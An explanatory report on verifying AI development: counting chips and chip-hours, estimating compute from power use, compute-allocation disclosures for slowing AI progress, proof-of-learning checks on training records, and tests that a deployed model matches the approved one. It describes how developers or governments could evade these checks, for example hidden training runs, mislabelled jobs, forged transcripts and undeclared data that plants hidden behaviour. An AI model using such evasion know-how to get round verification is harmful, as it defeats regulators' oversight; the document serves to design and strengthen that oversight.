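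Much of a remainder like this may have an innocent explanation. Some chips will have been broken, switched off or kept as spares. The verifier can check this by comparing repair records with power readings, since an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one. Other chips may have run non-AI work, such as scientific simulations. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to other kinds of chip, or identifying it from its code or the way it moves data.

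Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the goal as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so 3.6 million would not be enough.

### How much a 5% error can hide

That argument works for one month. If the account is off by 5% every month, about 5×10²⁴ FLOP can go unnoticed each month, and after two months the hidden work passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 19 months. The same account could therefore support a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 10²⁵.

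A verifier can enforce a threshold only if the error, multiplied by monthly capacity and by the number of months a secret run might last, stays below that threshold. For runs of up to six months on these 100,000 chips, a threshold of 10²⁵ requires an error below 1.6%, and a threshold of 10²⁶ requires one below 16%. With a million chips, the figures fall to 0.16% and 1.6%, so the accounting has to become more precise as companies buy more chips, even if the threshold stays the same.

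Independent errors partly cancel out, so if monthly errors are typically about 5%, the error in a year's total is typically only 1.4%. But a cheater would look for an error that repeats, such as a utilisation estimate that is always too low, and exploit it every month.

### Inspecting declared sites

Counting chips is the easiest step if the verifier can enter the building. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips do not leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of their report compares this to inspections under START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, and adds that inspectors would examine chips for tampering and audit the site's security. States could begin almost immediately with existing technology.

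Inspectors do not need to check every chip. If an owner has removed 5% of the declared chips, checking 60 randomly chosen positions gives a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If 1% are missing, inspectors need to check about 300 positions for the same chance. These figures assume that the owner can't move chips around ahead of the inspectors. Finding chips that were never on the inventory requires a different kind of search.

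Cameras and seals keep the count valid between visits. A seal shows if someone has opened a server, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Inspectors can also collect the data centre's log of chip activity and its meter readings. Baker and colleagues propose adopting the IAEA's practice of reading devices on site under the owner's supervision, so that no data has to leave over a network. The owner could inspect a random sample of the devices for unauthorised functions.

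Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors can check in person where chips are. Chips could one day prove their location remotely, such as by answering signals from several servers so quickly that they must be nearby, but an attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and preventing that requires better protection than current chips have. Access also helps verifiers classify work from outside measurements, because those allowed to see a data centre's code briefly can learn which patterns of power use belong to which tasks.

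The argument is convincing for verifying where chips are but weaker for verifying what they do, because an inspector standing next to a server can't see what it is computing. Giving inspectors more access also exposes more secrets, a trade-off that blocked many arms agreements. A domestic regulator with a legal right of entry can make this substitution more freely than a rival government can.

Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart see promise in wiring chips into groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Serving text to customers needs little outside traffic, since a thousand tokens take up a few kilobytes. Training across many groups needs far more, because the chips exchange gradients, which specify how to adjust the weights. For a model with 2×10¹¹ weights, one full set of gradients takes about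 400 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Unexplained chip-hours would then be less worrying because they would be hard to combine into one large training run. However, better methods of distributed training could weaken this protection.

Distributed training also makes it risky to ignore small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. At the speed and utilisation used above, one such site performs about 5×10²⁴ FLOP a month, which equals the 5% error at the large company.

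### Estimating work from electricity

Even with a perfect chip count, a verifier doesn't know how heavily the chips were used. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. They see no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even from physical measurements. They describe three approaches that each avoid part of this problem.

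The simplest is to assume that the company used its chips efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. Suppose the verifier assumes 40% and the company declares 1.04×10²⁶ FLOP, which appears to fill the month. If the company actually achieves 50%, it needs only 80% of its chip-hours for the declared work and can use the rest to do another 2.6×10²⁵ FLOP a month, enough to pass the EU threshold in 12 days. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest company achieves 40%, a fifth of that company's chip-hours will look suspicious.

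Baker and colleagues propose estimating the best achievable utilisation from similar work on similar clusters, or from theoretical models for more precision, but they expect significant uncertainty to remain. The verifier could also help an honest company become more efficient. Between rival states this would mean transferring technology, though the efficiency gain might be modest because developers already commonly reach about 50% utilisation in training. In 2025 they still listed predicting efficient utilisation as an open research challenge.

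A verifier can also estimate computation by measuring the energy the chips used and multiplying it by the number of operations they perform per joule. For example, a chip that draws 700 watts while performing 4×10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 5.7×10¹¹ operations per joule. Over 30 days, 100,000 such chips use 50.4 million kilowatt-hours, which gives the same 1.04×10²⁶ FLOP. If the verifier's figure for operations per joule is 10% too low, it underestimates the month's total by about 10²⁵ FLOP.

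That figure is hard to determine because it changes with the number format a program uses and how often the chip fetches data from memory. Running a chip faster also increases its power use by more than its output. Weather has an effect too. Meta noticed that its speed in training Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day, about as much as the total error a verifier could tolerate in the six-month example with a limit of 10²⁵.

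Chips also use electricity on repeated work. In training, recalculating an intermediate result can be quicker than retrieving it from memory. If a developer repeats the whole prediction step, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A verifier who accepts a developer's claim to have done this without checking it could miss undeclared work amounting to a quarter of the operations measured. If the verifier counts only six operations, a quarter of the work of an honest developer who repeats the step will be unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the amount of recalculation, which would make training somewhat less efficient. Inference normally doesn't involve this repetition, so the method suits it better.

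A third approach is to check whether power use and data traffic in each hour rise and fall as expected for the activity the company declared, since different kinds of work produce different patterns. The verifier could learn the expected pattern by running the declared work on similar chips of its own. A cheater might fit the declared work into fewer hours while imitating the usual pattern, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to test whether this is feasible. They would combine pattern checks with the assumption of efficient use, because a software change that raises utilisation may also alter the pattern.

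A few ordinary meters can record a whole data centre's power use, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment, which adds error. Measuring each chip's power use is more precise but may require modifying servers that hold thousands of chips. Inspectors would also have to check for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and both sides would have to trust the meters.

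### Disclosing where the compute goes

Companies could start publishing such accounts before any of these measurements are precise. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that frontier AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute, for example between AI research and development (R&D), safety research and "external inference" (running models for customers). Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, wants companies to begin "pacing", or deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability, and he sees the disclosures as the first step.

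*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a procedure for a company to account for its use of AI chips. The company logs every job on its chips, including the user, chip type, chip-hours and, depending on the job, the model and data involved. It converts different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into categories, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle. It might publish the result every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.

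Their example uses hypothetical numbers to show how the shares might look at a company today and after it shifted compute away from capabilities.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other serving of customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
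| R&D with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

According to Lifland, auditors must verify both that the compute they can see is allocated as the company claims and that the company has no hidden compute. To check the allocation, they can compare job logs with chip counts, power readings and bills. To rule out hidden compute, they need a complete inventory, including chips the company rents elsewhere.

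The published sample of projects would help with the first part. If a tenth of the compute in the safe-looking category went to capabilities work, a random sample of 30 projects would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. Readers would still have to recognise it from the company's description.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong reason to game it. They think extra auditing could keep the error around 6% even then. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported keeping to a 15% cap on capabilities work might actually be using 21%, or 40% more than allowed. This would still be far below the 66% in the example without pacing. But a company with 100,000 chips could use 6% of them to secretly complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about seven weeks. The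 disclosures are therefore much better suited to verifying a cap on total capabilities work than a limit on single training runs.

The scientific advisers to the United Nations wrote in 2025 that outsiders could verify the amount and allocation of compute, among other properties, already or in the near future. Companies have revealed little about either. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing omits how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing power. With that information, outsiders could estimate how many chip-hours the company bought, as a rough cross-check. For example, a company that spent $144 million in a month at an average of $2 per chip-hour bought 72 million chip-hours, equivalent to 100,000 chips running all month.

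Anthropic treats information about its compute as commercially sensitive, Infobae reports. OpenAI has promised its outside assessors model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things. The list quoted by ITPro does not include compute records, though assessors might obtain them through the technical documentation.

### Does every slowdown depend on compute disclosures?

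Lifland claims that nearly all proposals for pacing, short of shutting off the chips altogether, need verified compute allocation. He argues that a company can get around almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Even a rule about safeguards needs a fallback for companies that haven't met it, such as a pause in large training runs, and somebody then has to verify the pause at every data centre.

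He applies this to a rule that makes a company wait before using a new model internally. The auditors would have to check that no internal job runs the model, and that staff do not get around the wait by using the public version, or another company's model, for AI research. Both checks require separating internal from external work and accounting for all the compute.

Lifland also wants to slow research on better algorithms, which would continue if only training runs were delayed. Unused improvements would then build up, and capabilities could jump when training resumed. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year (the low end of the estimates cited earlier), a training run after a one-year delay would achieve what would have taken three times as much compute at the start. Rivals could also steal the improvements in the meantime. To slow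 this research, a verifier has to know how much compute goes to experiments, which a limit on training runs would not reveal.

These arguments establish that a verifier needs a complete account of the chips, but not that every rule needs all the categories. A verifier enforcing a ban on very large training runs, for example, can ignore whether a small experiment was meant to improve safety. Lifland rates his confidence as medium and says that publishing the results is less necessary than verifying them. Eight days later, his colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) made a softer claim in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the blog version of their plan. They call disclosures like these evidently necessary for limits on compute, but only "highly desirable" for other restrictions and safeguards.

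A report on chip-hours would show some ways of slowing down, such as moving staff to other work, only indirectly, if at all. The pacing plan from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would have companies move both compute and talent away from the most dangerous automated research once that research crossed a set threshold. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

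Safety research is the hardest category to verify. Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and admit that they can't give a precise definition. They think the exact line matters little as long as no work on the permitted side has large effects on capabilities. But someone still has to judge how large those effects are, often before the research is finished.

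Anthropic's current work shows how hard it is to separate safety research from capabilities research. Mynavi News reports that the company is revising its reinforcement learning tasks and training data to improve alignment. A model that follows its developers' intentions more reliably is safer, and probably also better at writing software. Under Dean and Larsen's broad definition, much of this work would count towards a 15% cap, so the cap could hold back safety research. A narrower definition would let companies relabel capabilities research as safety work, and they would be more tempted to do so as the cap tightened.

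The same problem affects Anthropic's 14-day wait. An auditor can't check it just by comparing two dates, because Anthropic allows safety and security research during the wait with models it has cleared for internal use. The auditor also has to know what each job was for. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days after large jumps in capability, which would give developers more to gain from mislabeling a job.

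The Institute for Progress would need still finer distinctions, because it wants to restrict only the riskiest kinds of automated research. In the institute's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms. They still recommend developing verification technology now, because their preferred approach would be impossible without preparation.

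Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, but they doubt that this would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making AI safe would take a slowdown of many years, much longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The auditors would then have to check governments as well as companies, and a government could order many people to keep false records.

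In that case, the totals could match perfectly even if entries in the log were false. A developer could declare a long run of a harmless model and use the same chip-hours to train a forbidden one. To detect this, the verifier has to test whether the declared computation took place.

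## Checking how a model was trained

To check an entry in a company's log of chip-hours, a verifier needs evidence the chip produced at the time, which the developer can't easily fake later. In a training run, the model's weights can serve as this evidence because they depend on all the data and settings used up to that point.

Shavit designed his monitoring system around this property. Chips save occasional fingerprints of the weights they hold, and the developer keeps a record of each training run. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer must show that every fingerprint they find came from a declared run that followed the rules.

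### Fingerprints and training records

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into shards of millions or billions of numbers and put one shard on each chip. Every training step changes the weights. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software pauses the chip briefly at random moments, so that the developer can't prepare, then copies the shard to the developer's own storage and computes a hash of it. The chip keeps the hash or sends a signed copy to a server the verifier trusts. Each pause may delay the other chips in the run, so Shavit's examples use an average of only one hash per chip every ten days.

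The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but it commits the developer to the weights the chip held.

Meanwhile, the developer keeps what Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in the order used, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. Developers already save checkpoints in large runs, though each checkpoint can take up terabytes. They would have to keep transcripts of small runs too, because a single shard doesn't show how large its run was.

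Inspectors check a sampled chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the developer must supply a matching transcript, at first only in hashed form. The full transcript goes into a trusted cluster, which tests it and reports whether it passed. The verifier can then use the same cluster to find out how much compute the training run took, whether the data included forbidden material, and how the finished model scores on agreed tests.

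### How many chips inspectors have to sample

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If the run used a fraction f of the chips and inspectors sample k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If a run uses 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them, as in the earlier check for missing chips. A sample of 300 is enough whether the company has 10,000 chips or a million, as long as the run uses 1% of them.

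The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from a complete list and that nobody has tampered with the fingerprints. The second assumption depends on secure hardware.

The estimated chance of detection also assumes that every chip in the run saved a fingerprint. If a chip saves one every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days, which lowers the chance of detection only slightly, to 94%. For a ten-day run, the chance of detection falls to 85%.

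A developer barely lowers its chance of being caught by using fewer chips for longer. If it uses 0.5% of its chips for twice as long, inspectors can sample twice during the run, and 600 samples again give a 95% chance of detection. Shavit calculates that even stretching a run to 100 times its length would reduce the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the total number of fingerprints stays the same.

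The inspectors' workload depends mainly on how large the training run is compared with the stock of chips. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to sample about 770 chips a year at a company with 100,000 H100s. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast, Shavit estimated 232,000 samples a year. If each inspector took 1,000 samples a year, this would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips, which would require roughly twice as many inspectors if they were as fast as the chips Shavit assumed.

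This guarantee has two gaps. A fingerprint saved before a run reaches the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs of at least twice the limit, though a verifier can compensate by halving the threshold. The guarantee also covers only chips that save fingerprints. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

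### Rerunning part of the training

A fingerprint is useful only if the verifier can tell a true transcript from an invented one. Rerunning all of the training would settle most doubts, but a government that routinely did this would need as much computing power as all its developers combined.

Jia and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). It was intended to let developers prove that they had trained a model, for instance in a dispute over ownership. The developer saves checkpoints of the weights at intervals, along with a list of the data used at each step, signatures of that data, and the settings. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random and picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It then does a partial re-execution, loading the first checkpoint of each pair, repeating the declared training steps and comparing the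 result with the second.

The two results will rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. As *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, the same program can give different results on different hardware, or even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently.

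The verifier therefore accepts a segment if

distance between the two end points / average distance moved during the segment < ε.

Suppose the weights moved 10 units in both the original and the rerun, and the two end points are 0.2 apart. The error is 0.2/10 = 0.02, which passes if the tolerance ε is 0.05. The verifier can choose ε by repeating honest training several times and measuring how much the results vary. It should be large enough that honest developers pass, but no larger, because extra tolerance leaves room for false records. *Hawkeye* describes reducing the variation by switching off the hardware features that cause it, or by rounding intermediate results so that small differences do not build up.

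The sampling formula also applies to segments. If a run has 1,000 segments of equal length and 10% are false, rerunning 30 of them takes 3% of the original compute and has a 96% chance of including a false one. If only one segment is false, the chance is 3%. Cryptographic proofs could replace reruns, but they are still slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) cites an earlier system that took 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image-recognition model.

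Published attacks show that the early proof-of-learning schemes are not secure. Governments also face a harder problem, because Jia and colleagues designed their scheme to resist a forger who uses less compute than the original training took, and a state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use more.

Most of the proposed fixes limit the developer's choices. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes computing the random seed from hashes of the whole dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit in one document produces a completely different order, so a developer can't declare a different dataset and keep the same training history. Shavit also suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, and that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as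 the IAEA does.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could also require intermediate results to be reproducible, compare the performance of successive checkpoints with known trends, and confirm that the code has the normal structure of a training program. They also suggest storing programs securely for later analysis, so that a developer who can deceive today's tests would still have to worry about future ones. These are practical rules without a proof of security, and new attacks may defeat them. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of partial rerunning as medium, with an expected timeline of one to five years.

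### Experiments on training data

Choi and colleagues also looked for tests cheap enough to apply to every segment. They used the fact that a language model temporarily fits the text it has just seen better than other text. Their measure is

memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage being tested,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. If the loss is 3.0 on unseen text and 2.8 on the passage, memorization is 0.2. It should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage, then slowly fade.

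The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models (70 million to 1 billion parameters), whose developers had released the exact order of the training data. Memorization peaked where expected and was clearer in larger models, but it seemed weaker near the end of training.

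One experiment left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data that the record listed for a training segment. A test using only 1% of the data consistently distinguished these segments from accurately recorded ones, even when only 5% was missing. The test result gives an upper limit on how much is missing, so a verifier would still have to rerun a suspicious segment to confirm the omission.

Undeclared additions were harder to find. Choi and colleagues trained the model on extra data in a single segment, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% more consisting of computer code. The memorization test missed these additions because a verifier can't test for passages it doesn't know about. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and rerunning it revealed the mismatch. They acknowledge that smaller additions could escape detection, including the few examples needed to plant hidden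 behaviour.

Their new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting reruns. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the training. If it has none, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun a chosen segment and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier would pick one of the shorter segments and repeat the request until a segment is small enough for the verifier to rerun.

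These results show that the basic idea works on small models. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5×10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual formula, and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is roughly 1.5 million times higher.

### Newer schemes from 2026

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the tolerance. Its scheme is for organizations that pay another company to adapt an existing model. Before the work begins, the customer or a third party runs part of the declared training on different types of chip and records how much the gradients vary. The limits for later checks are three times the largest differences found in these honest runs. After training, the provider commits to its checkpoints, and a committee reruns randomly chosen intervals.

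Su and colleagues calibrated the limits on nine types of Nvidia chip and one type of AMD chip. They tested language and image models, including the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. They detected every instance of four common deviations, such as skipping part of the data, and no adaptive attack they tried succeeded. Three earlier methods, including one that uses memorization, each failed against the adaptive attack in at least one setting.

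When Su and colleagues reused the limits for different data, settings or chips, they wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest intervals on average and 1.1% in the worst case. If errors are independent, an audit of 100 honest intervals would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm at the average rate and 67% at the worst rate. A verifier would therefore need to investigate an alarm before accusing anyone. The scheme also relies on an honest majority in the committee and does not keep data private during disputes, so rival states could not use it without changes.

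In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) fingerprint a model's weights at every update. Their program condenses the weights into a much smaller set of numbers, hashes those numbers and adds the hash to a log in which every entry depends on the one before. It also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. A false update should either change the fingerprint or alter so many weights that a replay would reveal it.

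If each update has an independent 1% chance of being replayed, the chance of detection is 95% with 300 false updates but only about 10% with ten. In tests with undeclared data spread evenly through training, Liu and Sharma caught nearly all additions that were large enough, according to earlier research, to plant hidden behaviour. They confirmed that Choi and colleagues' memorization test could not reliably detect additions.

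Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and their system made training take up to 19% longer. They designed it mainly to make published research more trustworthy. The practical version assumes that the developer can't forge the program that signs the log, even though it runs on the developer's own computers. That assumption may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, but it is a weak basis for a treaty with a government that employs skilled hackers.

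The extra computation could also be a problem. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. Su and colleagues' scheme added 14.3%, and both newer schemes are closer to 20% than to 1%, though engineers may be able to reduce the overhead.

### Records for reinforcement learning

Ordinary training on text uses data that exists before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data during training, so the developer can't fix the order of the whole dataset in advance. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit left the problem open. Neither Su and colleagues nor Liu and Sharma included reinforcement learning in their main experiments.

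Much of the computing in training also looks like inference. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, generating attempts took most of the compute, so a verifier who reran only the weight updates would check little more than a third of the work. From outside, generating attempts may resemble serving customers, and a developer could therefore declare part of its training as customer use.

A useful record would need to connect each attempt to the model version that produced it, the score it received and the update it influenced. It would include the prompt, the random seed and any responses from outside tools, since a website or program may respond differently later. If another model scored the attempt, the record would need to identify that model too. The verifier could then rerun a sample of attempts, recalculate their scores and repeat some of the updates.

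Baker and colleagues describe similar sampling for inference and think random variation from hardware can be controlled there with little overhead. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model keeps changing. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 updates, the verifier may have to repeat up to 99 updates to recover the version that produced a particular attempt. More frequent checkpoints would reduce this work but take more storage.

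Choi and colleagues offer a partial solution for data that arrives in large batches. The developer would compute a new seed from each batch and use it to set the order in which the model trains on that batch. This could work if the developer collects many attempts before each round of training. It would commit the developer to the attempts it used, but would not prove that the declared model had produced them.

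### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is easier to handle when the developer generates all of it before training, because the seed can then determine its order as usual. The verifier still has to establish where the data came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer hand over the program that produced it. The verifier could rerun a sample to confirm that the program produces the declared data, but it would also have to examine the program, since a developer could design one to produce harmful or misleading examples.

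Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, so the smaller model's training record is incomplete without the larger model's history. A developer could accurately record every step of the smaller model's training even if the larger model came from a forbidden run. It would help to require a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference, as Baker and colleagues propose.

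However, the inference needed may be too small to stand out. If the larger model has 2×10¹¹ active parameters, generating 10¹² tokens takes about 4×10²³ FLOP, or roughly 280,000 chip-hours at the speed and utilisation used earlier. For the company with 100,000 chips, that is less than a tenth of the 5% of chip-hours left unexplained in its monthly account. The verifier would therefore have to trace the training text to its source as well as add up chip-hours.

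If the larger model belongs to another company, the developer may have the model's answers but no record of how it was trained. The verifier would have to ask that company for the training record and for evidence that its model produced the answers.

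## Checking what is deployed

A regulator that approves a model for release, like a verifier tracing synthetic data, needs evidence that a particular model produced particular answers. The regulator bases its approval on tests of one set of weights, used with certain filters and instructions. A hash can show which file the company tested, but not which file its servers load a month later.

A company can cut costs by switching to a smaller model, quantizing the approved one (storing its weights in a less precise number format), or giving it less time to reason. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that customers can't detect such changes from the text alone if the company makes them on only a few requests. The changed model may also fail to refuse requests that the approved model refused in testing.

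Faults can have a similar effect without any intent to deceive. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the software from choosing the most likely next words, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### Comparing answers from outside

Anyone with an account can ask a deployed model the same questions many times and compare its answers with those of a reference copy. Answers are partly random, so a single one proves little and the test has to compare frequencies. Suppose the approved model answers "blue" 60% of the time when asked for its favourite colour, and the deployed model 45% of the time. With 400 answers from each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is strong evidence of a difference.

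*One Token Is Enough* (2026) builds a test from everyday questions of this kind, which a company can't easily recognise and treat differently. It also cites an earlier finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with those from Meta's own weights. Such differences therefore seem to be common, but the finding doesn't show what caused them. Some companies may have quantized the model to save money, and others may have made a mistake.

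A company might also replace the model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for this case. For each question, the test ranks one answer from the deployed model among the answers the reference copy might give. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The questions have to resemble ordinary traffic so that the company can't pick them out and send them to the approved model.

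Short answers are easy to collect, but the number needed rises steeply as substitution becomes rarer. If the company in the colour example replaced the model for only 10% of requests, the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 1.5. Equally strong evidence would require about 100 times as many answers, or 40,000 from each model.

How well outside tests work also depends on the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports how well a simple text classifier could tell 4-bit versions of Llama 3 from the originals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 1.00 for the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.53 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

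Outside testers need only an ordinary account from the company, but they also need reference answers to compare the model's answers with. If the weights are secret, testers could record the model's answers during the pre-release tests and repeat the questions later. If the answers differed, they would know that something had changed, but not necessarily whether it was the model, its instructions or its number format.

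### Why identical requests get different answers

A verifier can check individual answers by re-running logged requests on a reference copy. The two answers often differ even when the company is honest because, as in training, the order in which a chip adds numbers affects how it rounds them. When a model is serving users, that order depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the chip is processing together). Batch size changes from moment to moment with demand.

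The rounding differences are usually too small to matter. But if two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, which changes the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

Verifiers can keep the two answers from diverging by feeding the reference copy the logged prompt and logged answer together, instead of having it generate its own answer. They then check at each token whether the reference would have produced the same one. This is also faster than generating an answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model partly on computers it did not control, describes checks up to 100 times faster than the original generation.

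### From approximate to exact matching

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) compares the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each token. Rounding affects large activations less than small ones, so the method records only the 128 largest in the last layer, once every 32 tokens. It compresses these into 258 bytes, instead of the roughly 262,000 needed to store the activations directly. The verifier recalculates the activations and accepts small differences.

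In tests on three models with about 8 to 10 billion parameters, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of chip. But Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold for all models missed smaller changes such as quantization.

Activations also can't prove that the approved model wrote the answer. A company could write it with another model, run the text through the approved one and record matching activations. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, therefore checks the choice of each token. The company and the verifier use the same random seed, which fixes the random numbers that the software adds to the model's scores before it picks the token with the highest total. The verifier calculates

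gap = highest total − total of the logged token.

The gap is zero if the reference would have picked the same token. If the highest total is 14.20 and the logged token has 14.18, rounding could explain the gap of 0.02, but it could hardly explain a gap of 3. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs on various chips.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. At a 1% false alarm rate, the method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens, without requiring extra computation from the company. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and on the largest model a slight increase in randomness was hard to detect when the verifier had to allow for different chips. A variant that compares compressed activations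 needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization, but like TOPLOC it doesn't show who chose the words.

Setting the tolerance is a policy question as well as a technical one, because a regulator has to specify which reductions in numerical precision still leave the company with the approved model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) treats a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers as an attack, while Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a verifier could set its tolerance by the noise from storing part of the model's working memory in 8 bits.

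*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tries to remove the tolerance. The company records the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the model across chips, and the batch size at each step. A verifier with this record and the same type of chip can reproduce the results to the last bit. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. For one part of a four-billion-parameter model, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values.

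An alternative is to use software whose results don't depend on batch size. An early version reduced the number of tokens a system could process by about 20%, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims that its own version reduces it very little. Cankaya's approach avoids this slowdown by recording the batch size, one extra number per step. However, its imitation program covers only Nvidia chips and dense models, and most frontier models are not dense. It also can't handle a few programs for quantized models, because they add numbers in an unpredictable order that nobody can reproduce.

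### Re-running 10,000 answers a day

Suppose a company gives 10 million answers a day and a verifier re-runs a random 10,000 of them (0.1%). If a substitute model produced 1% of the company's answers, the sample should contain about 100 from the substitute. On most days the number would fall between about 80 and 120, and the probability of drawing none is practically zero.

If the test also wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, it will raise about 99 false alarms, for a total of about 199 flagged answers. An honest company would have about 100 flagged answers. The verifier could easily tell the two companies apart, but only about half of the dishonest company's flagged answers would be real substitutions, so the verifier couldn't treat any one of them as proof.

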